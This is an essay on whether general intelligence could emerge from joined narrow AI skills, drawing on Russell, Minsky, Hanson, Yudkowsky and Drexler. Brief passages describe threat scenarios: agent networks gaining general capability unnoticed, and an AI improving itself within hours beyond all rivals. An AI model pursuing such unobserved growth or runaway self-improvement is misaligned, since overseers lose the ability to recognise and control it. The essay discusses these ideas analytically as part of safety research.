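# Whether general intelligence can emerge from many narrow competences without anyone understanding it

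## What does it mean for general intelligence to emerge from narrow skills?

A narrow competence is the ability to do one kind of task well, such as playing chess or translating text, with no ability outside it. General intelligence is the ability to succeed at or learn nearly any cognitive task, including tasks that a system's builders did not foresee. Humans are the usual example. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built many machines with narrow competences, and for seventy years they have argued about how to get from these to a machine with general intelligence, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

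On the patchwork view, somebody could produce general intelligence by joining enough narrow competences, without needing a theory of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, holds what can be called the breakthrough view, that general intelligence needs a few new methods that work on any subject. According to the podcast summary *Stuart Russell* (2026), he still thought in February 2026 that AGI was several major breakthroughs away.

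The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that narrow successes add up to general intelligence by themselves. *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), an essay by the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes two examples. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined between 100 and 200 million chess positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but engineers then found it very hard to apply any of that ability to another task. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. When the company tried to turn it into a physician, it ended up with a set of assistants for routine work. Both machines lacked transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another.

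### What counts as general

Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is, and therefore about what would count as reaching it. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, Russell describes a machine that can do, or very quickly learn to do, any task that people can do with their intellects, at least as well as they can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, and scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

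Others think the word "general" is the mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people specialize in whatever evolution made important and cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player alive, who plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and his colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory and data to do that.

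More usefully, they distinguish definitions based on what a system *can do* from those based on what it *can learn to do*. A large enough collection of skills might meet a definition of the first kind, but it is much less clear that it would meet one of the second.

Evidence about what machines do will not by itself settle such disputes. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides largely agreed about the model's behaviour but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Some researchers prefer to grade AGI by degree rather than give a yes or no. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale, and formal definitions also exist. The working definition at the start, "succeed at, or learn", is deliberately loose. It is still more demanding than the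 "general-purpose AI" of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which means AI that performs a variety of tasks rather than one.

### Networks, language models and rewards

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Researchers choose the architecture, meaning how many units there are and how they connect, but a learning algorithm sets the weights. The weights usually start as small random numbers, and the algorithm adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) explains that whatever the network has learned is stored in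 its weights.

A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. This training also taught models to use grammar, write computer code and recall facts, which many people did not expect. In reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, the system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn reward. DeepMind used this method to train programs that mastered a range of arcade games.

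### An assistant made of parts

A hypothetical assistant has a chess engine that programmers wrote by hand and that looks ahead through possible moves, a translator that is a neural network trained on pairs of sentences, and a route planner that searches a street map for the shortest way between two addresses. A router, which is a short list of rules, sends each piece of a request to one of these parts and can feed one part's output into another.

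A visitor to Berlin writes to the system in German. She asks how to walk from the main station to a chess club, whose address she gives, and what White should play in a puzzle she has copied from the club's poster. The router sends her message to the translator, which returns it in English. The router finds two addresses in the English text and passes them to the route planner, which returns a list of streets. It also finds a chess position and passes it to the engine, which returns a move. The router then sends both results back through the translator, and the visitor gets her answer in German.

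No part could have done this alone, since neither the chess engine nor the translator knows both chess and German. Composition is combining known skills to do a task that none of them does by itself. Integration is whatever lets the parts exchange results and serve one goal. In this assistant, it consists of the router and the use of English for everything the parts pass to each other. Integration can be much tighter. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes a coordination strategy, in which a text model directs other models, from a unified strategy, in which one model does everything and the skills share the same weights.

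Loose integration can cause its own failures. Melanie Mitchell once asked ChatGPT to draw a room with no elephant in it. The picture included an elephant, but the chatbot told her it didn't. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell attribute this to the chatbot and the image generator being separate systems at the time. The chatbot sent instructions to the generator but never received the picture, so it couldn't check the result.

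The visitor writes again, this time from inside the club. Under the members' house rule, a piece that has just made a capture may not move on its owner's next turn. What should White play?

A person who knows chess can learn the house rule in a minute and then play, perhaps badly. The assistant cannot, because its chess engine has the ordinary rules built in and will return the best move for ordinary chess, which may be illegal under the house rule. The translator can put the rule into every language it covers, and the route planner has nothing to work on. Changing the order of the parts does not help, because nothing in the assistant can turn a sentence about a rule into a changed search. The engine and the route planner both already use the method the problem calls for, searching through sequences of steps, but their programmers tied one search to a chessboard and the other to a map.

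A defender of the patchwork view could reply by adding a part that plays chess variants. That handles this request, but the same problem returns with the next request the builders did not foresee. On a "can do" definition, they might eventually cover enough requests for the system to count as generally intelligent. On a "can learn" definition, they make no progress until one of the parts can itself learn across subjects, and such a part looks much like the sort of method Russell says is missing.

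The other reply is to improve the router until it can read the house rule and rewrite the engine to fit. The request then succeeds, but most of what anyone would call general in the assistant has moved into the router. The same issue arises in *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that systems of specialised agents are a better route to AGI than one ever larger model. Its argument starts with a mathematical comparison between a single learner and a set of specialists behind a router. That router assigns every input to one of a fixed number of task types, and the result assumes that the router's mistakes are negligible. Under those assumptions, the specialists easily outperform the single learner. The house rule belongs to none of those types, so the result doesn't cover the hard part, which is recognising that the rule doesn't fit and responding sensibly.

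### Emergence

The claim that general intelligence could *emerge* from narrow skills is stronger than the claim that somebody could assemble it from them. In this debate, an ability emerges when a whole has it, none of the parts has it, and nobody designed it in. The German answer about the walk and the puzzle fails the last condition, because programmers wrote the rules that produced it. It would count as emergence if they had supplied only the parts and a common language, and the parts had then begun to combine in ways nobody wrote down.

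Scientists use "emergence" in several other ways, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that no single definition is generally accepted. Work on language models often uses the term for a sudden jump in ability as models grow. On a test of three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 13 billion weights scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want a stricter definition, which requires a new and simpler level of description that still predicts what the system does, as when we predict the flow of water from pressure and mass without tracking the molecules.

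They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which bears on the patchwork view. A pocket calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but it cannot adapt one of its procedures to a new purpose or draw an analogy between two of them. A gifted mathematician, they write, is clearly not "just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators"; such a person applies a few ideas to many problems. This describes well what the assistant lacks. It is weaker as an argument that no assemblage could ever become intelligent, because it rests on a picture of how mathematicians think and not on any attempt to build the assemblage.

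### Two questions and four positions

The patchwork view claims that joining narrow competences is enough to produce general intelligence, without new methods, and that the builders need not understand what they are building. A person can accept both claims, neither, or just one of them, which gives four positions.

| | Nobody needs a theory | Somebody needs a theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Joined narrow competences suffice** | Specialists add up to general intelligence once they can exchange work | Specialists add up only if people work out how to join them |
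| **New general methods are needed** | Search or training can find the methods without anyone understanding them | People must understand the methods before they can build them |

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, describe a future that fits the top left cell in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general capability may first appear in a network of agents (AI programs that act on their own) that each fall short of AGI but hand tasks to one another. It might form without a central orchestrator and without anyone recognising it straight away. They consider this scenario plausible and neglected by safety research, but do not claim that it must happen.

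*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) belongs at the top right, although the layer it proposes would coordinate patterns inside language models rather than separate programs like a chess engine. It argues that most of the patterns already exist, but that they lack a designed layer above them to check their use and keep track of what has happened so far. There is some evidence that coordination does not arise on its own. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI researchers ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, the agents readily settled during training into working separately instead of dividing up the labour. This shows that joining separate parts is hard, but not whether it takes a theory or only more trial and error.

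The bottom-right position is the oldest of the four in spirit. The scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 worked from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, so they expected to describe intelligence before building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took a similar view in a 2008 post. According to MinibearRex's summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he held that a common way to fail was to try to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is. A reader replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people do not understand and that beat the alternatives. Combined with the premise that new general methods are needed, that reply becomes the bottom-left position. Russell belongs somewhere in the bottom row.

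### Three things one might understand

Yudkowsky and the reader may mean different things by "understanding intelligence", which has at least three senses. It can mean having a definition of general intelligence that lets us tell whether a system has it. It can mean knowing how the finished system produces its behaviour. It can also mean having a procedure that reliably produces such a system, whether or not anyone can explain how the system works.

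The imaginary assistant shows that people can have some of these without the others. Its programmers have all three for chess. They can say what winning is, follow the engine's search line by line, and write the program again. For the translator, they have a recipe and a rough idea of what makes a translation good, but they understand very little of the mechanism.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) centre their argument on the gap between knowing how to train a network and knowing how the trained network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do. Anyone can inspect the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

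They suspect that this is more than a temporary problem. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, even though a game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and a system that handled a broad range of human tasks should be even harder to summarize, because much of what it has to know (that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them) doesn't follow from any principle. They allow that someone may one day find a compact description. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more hopeful about this. It concedes that research has been slow but maintains that intelligence is intelligible in principle, partly because claims that something is beyond explanation have a very poor record in science.

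A method for building general intelligence can also work without a definition of it. Language models are trained to predict the next word, and that objective doesn't include any measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, define general intelligence in enough detail to score systems against it, but their definition doesn't explain how to build one that would score 100%.

The reader's reply to Yudkowsky works against the demand that builders understand the mechanism, since people who train networks get results without understanding it. But they do have a recipe, and the reply gives no reason to think anyone could manage without one. The reply also doesn't address the lack of a definition of general intelligence. A team with a good enough recipe and no definition could build a general intelligence but would have trouble recognizing it.

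## What did Stuart Russell answer, and which breakthroughs did he say were missing?

Stuart Russell, by contrast, has had a definition of intelligence since around 1990 but thinks that a good part of the recipe is missing. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) defines intelligence as the ability to act successfully, which means choosing actions that are likely to achieve one's objectives. No machine can always choose the best action, even on a chessboard, because working it out would take far too long, so Russell starts from the machine's limits. A computer with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, and for any class of environments, one of those programs (or a small group of equally good ones) does better on average than all the rest. He calls that program bounded optimal and thinks AI researchers should aim for it, though the definition doesn't include a method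 for finding it.

Russell's case against the patchwork view has to be pieced together from what he said between 2017 and 2020, often in interviews about the risks of AI. He came closest to the question itself on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019, when the host, Lucas Perry, asked him about "tool AI", the idea of building only systems that each have one specific purpose. Russell said he disagreed with people who think a large collection of such systems would be nothing to worry about. But they were discussing safety, and Perry didn't ask whether the collection could become generally intelligent.

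### One process for every game

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell objects to thinking of AI as "a collection of algorithms". He points out that engineers have very good algorithms for two-player games, but need a completely new one for three players, and another for a two-player game with dice, such as backgammon. But a person who plays chess can take up backgammon without being given a new algorithm. Russell concludes that human play must come from a more general process for deciding what to think about.

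Russell calls that process rational metareasoning. At any moment a player could do many different calculations. The value of each is how much she can expect it to improve her final decision, and she does the most valuable one first. Suppose she gives her rook move a 60% chance of winning and her knight move 50%. Ten more seconds on the knight move have a one-in-five chance of raising her estimate for it to 80%, in which case she would switch and gain 20 percentage points. Otherwise she plays the rook move. The ten seconds are therefore worth a fifth of 20 points, or 4 points. If she rates a pawn move at 10% and no amount of thought could raise that above 30%, thinking about it is worth nothing, because it can't change what she plays. For much the same reason, Russell says, people don't bother to work out how they would win if their opponent made a stupid reply.

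This way of choosing calculations is domain-independent, so it would work equally well for backgammon, a game with six players or a delivery route. Russell says he got very good results when he used it to control the search in game-playing programs, but those results fall well short of showing that one program can play every game. The player in the example also still needs some experience of chess to know that spending ten seconds on the knight move has a one-in-five chance of being useful. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, too. If people can learn backgammon without an engineer, they must already have the abilities they need, but those abilities might come from one process or from twenty.

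### Adding rules and removing assumptions

Russell's best example of a patchwork going wrong is the early versions of Google's self-driving car, which he described to the writer Martin Ford in *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview in the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*. The car had a vision system that picked out vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings, and a controller that applied rules about what to do. Every day the engineers added more rules. For example, the car might meet a little girl cycling the wrong way round a roundabout, and they would have no rule for that. Russell thought this design would probably never work, because there would always be another rule to add and a missing one could kill somebody.

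Programmers give a chess program the rules of the game and have it examine the consequences of possible moves, rather than writing a rule for each position. Russell wants a car to do the same whenever it meets something for which it has no ready response. He told Ford that many driving situations need ready responses, but he objects to relying on them alone, as the imaginary assistant did at the chess club.

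Russell doesn't say how many rules Google had or how fast the number was growing, so the example is hard to weigh. If the engineers were adding fewer rules each month, a defender of the patchwork view could say that the car was on its way to handling nearly every situation. Russell's confidence seems to come from the idea that roads never stop producing surprises, which is plausible but leaves open how rare the remaining surprises would become.

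Russell's comments on AlphaZero show his alternative most clearly. This DeepMind program taught itself Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) to a superhuman standard in less than 24 hours, using the same software for all three. Russell told Ford that he wasn't particularly surprised. In all three games, two players take turns, chance plays no part, both can see the whole board, and the program knows the rules. Researchers had long known algorithms for problems of that form. AlphaZero can't play poker, because it has no way to estimate cards it can't see. It also can't handle unpredictable events or a world whose rules it hasn't been given.

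Russell said that if researchers could gradually remove those limitations, they would eventually have a system that could learn to operate successfully in almost any circumstances. People could ask it to design a fast boat or lay the table for dinner. It might read everything ever written about canine medicine and work out what was wrong with their dog.

On Russell's account, AlphaZero lacks the ability to deal with hidden information, chance and unknown rules, rather than separate parts for subjects such as boats and dogs. These problems turn up in every subject, so a method that dealt with them properly in one should be useful in the others.

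But Russell admits that removing even one assumption can take a different kind of algorithm. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, impressed him, but he described it as several contributions pieced together from 10 or 15 years of research. He wasn't convinced that its techniques would scale, since researchers had needed a decade to get from one version of poker to a slightly larger one. If researchers keep needing a new algorithm for each assumption they drop, AI will end up as the collection of algorithms that Russell said it shouldn't be. He also needs to claim that one program could drop all the assumptions together. AlphaZero is not much evidence for this, because its three games all share the same assumptions.

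### The missing abilities

Russell told Michael Wiederstein (2019), in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, that machines still needed a real understanding of language, control over their own thinking, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, and the ability to reason and plan over long periods. A few months later, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that about half a dozen major breakthroughs were missing. Russell had himself worked on control over thinking, which is the purpose of rational metareasoning.

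Russell told Ford that his test for understanding language is whether a machine can read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, not multiple-choice ones, and show how it derived its answers. A machine that managed this in a principled way should be able to go on to physics and then biology textbooks. The derivations matter because a program can pass an exam by matching words statistically, as Russell told Carroll one Japanese system had done. He still named language among the missing breakthroughs in *Controlling AI*, a podcast he recorded with an investor in January 2020 (Russell and Chen, 2020).

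Language matters so much to Russell partly because he thought machines would have to learn from what people say and write. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell doubted that people would ever type in everything an assistant needs to know as logical statements. For example, an assistant that receives the message "Johnny's in the hospital with a broken arm" has to know whether Johnny is its owner's son, great-grandfather or cat.

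Russell illustrates cumulative learning with a child who sees a single, often crude, drawing of a giraffe in a picture book and can then recognize giraffes for the rest of her life. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, needed thousands or even millions of examples to learn concepts this simple. Russell's explanation is that the child already knows a great deal. She knows, for instance, what it means for an animal to belong to a kind, and that its kind doesn't depend on who owns it.

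Suppose a learner starts with 1,000 equally likely ideas of what "giraffe" might mean. Being told whether a picture shows a giraffe rules out, on average, at most half of the remaining ideas, so she needs about ten pictures to identify the right one. A child who learns the word from a single picture must have used what she already knew to rule out nearly all of the ideas before seeing it. Russell's doctoral research was about how a learning system could use prior knowledge in this way. In 2017 he wrote that learning from a blank slate might explain the first five minutes of a human life.

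Russell told Wiederstein that the most important item on the list is planning over long periods. AlphaGo, the program that came before AlphaZero, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about moving one's muscles. He told Carroll that 50 such commands would cover about a tenth of a second, and that doing a PhD takes a trillion of them. These last two figures don't match well, because 50 commands in a tenth of a second is 500 a second, and at that rate a trillion would take more than sixty years, much longer than a PhD.

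The argument holds despite the discrepancy, because looking further ahead gets harder so quickly. With only two options for each command, there are about a million billion possible sequences of 50 commands. For 500 commands, which cover one second, the number of sequences has 151 digits. No improvement in hardware will let a robot plan a trip to the office by looking ahead command by command.

People plan at several levels. Someone decides to fly to Paris tomorrow, works out how to get to the airport when the time comes, and doesn't plan her finger movements until she is holding the door handle. Machines could already plan like this when people supplied the levels. Russell told Carroll that researchers had used such programs to schedule a month of work in a factory, down to something like 600 million operations. But they didn't know how a machine could invent the levels for itself, so that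 "fly to Paris" became a single step it could reason about.

In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell says that he didn't invent actions such as taking the Metro or doing a PhD. Civilization built up a library of them over centuries, and each of us learns them and combines them in new ways. He went further with Carroll, saying that in some sense the intelligence isn't really in the individual at all. This is a little at odds with the breakthrough view, because people with no theory of intelligence assembled the library piece by piece, and it made them far more capable. That is close to how, on the patchwork view, a general machine would come about. Russell could answer that the library is useless without somebody who can combine its contents and add to it, and that nobody knew how to build a machine that could do either well enough.

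### Joining what already exists

Russell thought each breakthrough on his list was necessary, but he was less sure that together they would be enough. He told Carroll that machines might have all of these abilities and still not work, because of something nobody had thought of, though he expected them to be close by then.

Russell also told Ford that many of the building blocks of general intelligence had existed for decades. Researchers knew how to represent knowledge in logic and draw conclusions from it, and they knew how to make neural networks learn, but they hadn't worked out how to combine the two.

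Russell used the game of Go to explain to Pinker what neural networks and logical programs each lack. A player's pieces die when the enemy surrounds them, anywhere on the board. In a logical language or a programming language, one can say "for every square" and state the rule once. A plain neural network can't express the rule this way, so it needs a separate piece of circuit for each of the board's 361 points and has to learn the rule 361 times. A logical program's weakness is that somebody usually has to write down its knowledge.

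Russell's research group worked on one way of getting both. In probabilistic programming, people write down what they know about a subject, including how uncertain they are, and the program combines this with data to work out what probably happened. One such system monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty. It uses a model of how seismic signals travel through the earth, along with readings from detection stations, to infer where events took place and which might have been explosions. The system seems to work well, but people had to supply the geophysics.

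Russell told Carroll that whoever found out how to integrate deep learning with the older methods would be able to make the next set of breakthroughs. This is close to the patchwork view, since some of the parts he needs already exist and have to be joined. But he wants to join methods that each apply to many subjects, such as learning and logical reasoning, rather than finished skills like a chess engine or a translator. He also expects the joining to take a new idea, whereas on the purest form of the patchwork view it takes only connections and perhaps some time.

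### What a narrow task can leave behind

Russell also agrees with the other side about the value of narrow work. Some researchers use the term AGI to distinguish themselves from colleagues who they think have lost sight of the long-term goal and build narrow applications. Russell told McKinsey that there isn't much evidence "that narrow AI actually exists".

His example is a group at the telephone company AT&T in the 1990s that was trying to get machines to read handwritten digits for banks and the US Postal Service. He could hardly think of a more tedious task. In the 2019 podcast with Perry, he described two ways to approach it. Programmers can write a test for each character, defining an S, for example, as a curvy line with three bends and no loops, or they can build a system that learns from labelled images. Yann LeCun, who worked at AT&T, took the second approach, and Russell credits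 him with inventing convolutional neural networks in the process. These networks use the same few weights at every position in an image, so they don't have to relearn a pattern for each place it might appear. In Russell's telling, the deep learning that grew out of this work largely solved object recognition, speech recognition and machine translation.

This story partly supports the patchwork view, since a team with no theory of general intelligence brought it closer by working on a narrow problem. But only the team's method spread. Nobody built a speech recognizer by connecting it to a machine for reading cheques, and if the team had written special tests for each character instead, it would have had a working cheque reader but no method for others to use. The story therefore supports doing narrow work much more strongly than it supports the idea that the finished products will combine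 into general intelligence.

It also shows that, for Russell, a breakthrough requires someone to have the idea, even if no one can explain why it works. He told Ford that deep learning was still largely "a kind of magic" and that no one really knew why it worked so well on images and speech. This places him between the two cells in the bottom row of the table of four positions.

### Bigger machines and sudden ideas

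Russell told Ford that the missing breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", which is the easiest part of his position to test. In June 2020, he told Pinker that his response to people who said they would scale up deep learning by another three orders of magnitude and get something more intelligent than humans was "I just smile." He argued that the universe doesn't contain enough data for a machine to learn, from examples alone, how to choose its next action based on everything it has ever perceived. He expected machines to understand language in a simplified sense by the end of the decade, but he thought this would come from combining deep learning with symbolic and probabilistic methods.

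If he is right, nobody can forecast general intelligence by extrapolating from growth in computing power. He likes to illustrate this with a story from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, declared that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and thought of the neutron chain reaction about sixteen hours after Rutherford had spoken.

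In 2017 Russell had been more careful with the comparison. He wrote that Szilard's problem needed one key idea while AI needs several, so he didn't think AI could go from "never" to solved overnight. Even Szilard's idea took another five or six years to demonstrate. The two versions are compatible, since any one breakthrough might come tomorrow while the whole set takes decades. When pressed for a date, Russell told Ford that he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, and he told Carroll that he expected human-level AI towards the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) was willing to sketch how existing AI would develop over the next decade but called the breakthroughs to general-purpose AI much harder to predict. He still seems to doubt that scaling is enough. According to the podcast summary *Stuart Russell*, he said in February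 2026 that scaling had only allowed people to pretend that the limits of current methods didn't exist.

The remark about datasets and machines would be false if one of the missing abilities appeared in a system that differed from those of 2018 only in having more data and computing power. Russell's own account of the history makes it hard to judge whether that has happened. He told Ford that Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov demonstrated decades-old ideas running on faster hardware. Likewise, he said researchers had had the tools for machine perception since the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that good engineering, large datasets and powerful computers finally made them work.

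So data and hardware matter in Russell's account, because they can determine when an old idea starts to work. If a machine learned to understand language in the same way, he could say that the breakthrough had happened years earlier and that everyone, including him, had missed it. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to establish which ideas already existed in 2018, then check whether the new ability needed any others.

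## Why do some researchers expect many specialised systems to add up to a general one?

Marvin Minsky thought that a mind is very like a collection of algorithms, though Russell objects to treating AI as one. In the late 1960s, at MIT's AI laboratory, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built a robot that looked at a structure of children's blocks through a camera and copied it with a mechanical hand. According to Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), they found that no single method ever worked well by itself. For instance, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the picture alone, so they also had to give it knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. They concluded that only a society of many different processes could do the job, and that minds must work the same way.

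The robot is weaker evidence now than it was then, because deep learning has, by Russell's account, largely solved object recognition, and did so with one kind of network. But Minsky later developed a theory that doesn't depend on the robot.

### Parts with no intelligence

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) set out to explain how intelligence could come from things that have none. He calls the smallest parts of a mind agents. They are much simpler than the AI programs now called agents, and each can do only some small thing that takes no thought. In his main example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place for the tower, add a block and decide whether the tower is high enough. Adding a block takes more agents, which find a block, pick it up and put it on top, and these rely on agents for seeing, grasping, moving and letting go.

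From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside it there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky made it a rule that no agent may be intelligent. In *The World of Blocks*, a part of the book, he compares a theory that breaks this rule to a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed as hiding a dwarf. Whenever an agent would have to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler ones.

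Minsky writes that agents produce intelligence when we join them "in certain very special ways", which Singh collects from throughout the book. The most common is the K-line. It records which agents were active when a group of them solved a problem, and can switch them on again when a similar problem turns up. Another is the difference-engine, which compares the present situation with the goal and switches on agents that can reduce the difference.

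Suppose the child is copying a picture of three stacked blocks with a blue one on top, and she has stacked two red ones. Her tower is too short, so a difference-engine activates the K-line for adding a block, and she adds another red one. The height now matches but the top colour doesn't, so the difference-engine activates the K-line for swapping a block. She swaps the top block for a blue one, and the tower matches the picture even though no agent understands towers.

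The organising machinery does seem to be general, however. Minsky took the difference-engine from the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and it applies to any problem where one can compare what one has with what one wants. He also proposed a "B-brain" that monitors the rest of the mind instead of the world and detects when the mind is repeating itself without making progress, whatever the subject. Both are domain-independent methods, which Russell says general intelligence needs. So even on Minsky's account, narrow agents aren't enough without some general machinery to run them.

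Machinery can be general without being intelligent. A K-line only turns on a set of switches, and it works equally well for towers and tax returns. Minsky also thought there was no single way to build a difference-engine, because comparing two towers takes different parts from comparing two arguments. If he is right, a mind's generality comes from a few simple schemes that narrow parts fill in, without an intelligent part hidden inside.

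Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Singh reports that few people have tried to build much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments. Exchanging results is a particular difficulty, and it is worst for the simplest agents, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that anything in another agent corresponds to them. The imaginary assistant in Berlin avoided this problem only because its programmers had chosen English as a common language.

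### Many tools and much content

Minsky held that some of the most important steps in mental growth are new ways of managing what one already knows. The economist Robin Hanson gives much more weight to the quantity of skills and knowledge than to how they are managed. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

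The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson was mainly about speed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains that Yudkowsky thought it likely that an AI would at some point improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it was far smarter than anything else around. Whether that could happen depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If it rests on a handful of insights, a small project could find them and leave everybody else behind, but nobody is going to acquire thousands of tools in a week when each takes money and effort to make.

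In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson argues that intelligence requires thousands of tools by comparing it with subjects such as code-breaking and ecology. Codes differ so much, and fail in such different ways, that no single method seems able to break them all, so a code-breaker has to know many particular things. Ecologists need similarly detailed knowledge to predict which species live in a particular forest. Hanson thinks brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task. The architecture that organises the modules matters too, but usually much less than having more and better modules. He adds that if software firms were competing to build such modules, most ways of improving one or finding a new one would cost more than they earned.

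Hanson made a related point in "I Heart Cyc", part of his debate with Yudkowsky. Cyc was Douglas Lenat's project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program, EURISKO, that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this reasonable. Russell's child, who needs only one drawing of a giraffe, is a good example of Lenat's point.

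Hanson's comparisons show that nobody can work out the details of codes or forests from a few general principles, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A generally intelligent person only has to be able to learn those details when she needs them, and a code-breaker learned about codes with the same brain that learned to cook. Even if the world is full of detail that no theory predicts, one method of learning could be enough to pick it up. Hanson would say that the brain's ability to learn is itself a collection of modules, which may be true, but code-breaking is no evidence for it.

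Yudkowsky replied that the difference between humans and chimpanzees looks like a matter of architecture. Chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as ours, and evolution had little time to add thousands of new tools one by one in the few million years since the two lines separated. Yet only humans have learned to farm or travelled to the moon. On this view, a few changes to the design of the brain made most of the difference, and a few changes to the design of an AI might make a similar difference.

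Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that people exaggerate how much smarter an individual human is than a chimpanzee. Human brains are about three times larger, and humans beat chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, but chimpanzees have better working memory and can apparently win at certain video games, including some that involve navigating complex mazes. He thinks specific differences matter more, including the human ability to learn languages.

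If language is a large part of the answer, it supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language is one ability, and acquiring it doesn't seem to have taken thousands of separate inventions, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But much of its value to any one person is access to what millions of others have found out, which is what Hanson means by content. A person who grew up with nobody to talk to would have the full human architecture but would probably achieve very little. A chimpanzee would gain nothing from a library because it can't read. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that content is enough than against the idea that content is necessary.

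Deep learning's results since then only partly support Hanson's view. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggests that his view implied deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own custom engineering. Language models are evidence against that requirement, since one architecture and one kind of training produced translation, programming and much else. But these models got their abilities from an enormous amount of text, which supports Hanson's view that content matters. A trained network may also contain many separate tools that nobody deliberately put there. In that case, Hanson would be right that intelligence consists of many tools, but wrong about how people would acquire them.

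### Making new parts on demand

However many tools Hanson's collection contains, somebody can ask for something that none of them does. K. Eric Drexler's answer is to add a tool for making tools. His report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes advanced AI as a growing set of services instead of a single artificial mind. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a letter is an example.

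Drexler calls the whole set "comprehensive AI services". In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people tend to use it to mean one agent, and he was describing a body of technology that could produce agents among other things.

A fixed set of services, however large, would be general only on a "can do" definition. Drexler's argument depends on a service that develops new services. When researchers make a service today, they take a problem, define a space of possible solutions, decide how to score them and run an optimisation technique to search for one that scores well. Drexler argues that these steps are also tasks, so AI systems could take them over, and each of those systems could be specialised.

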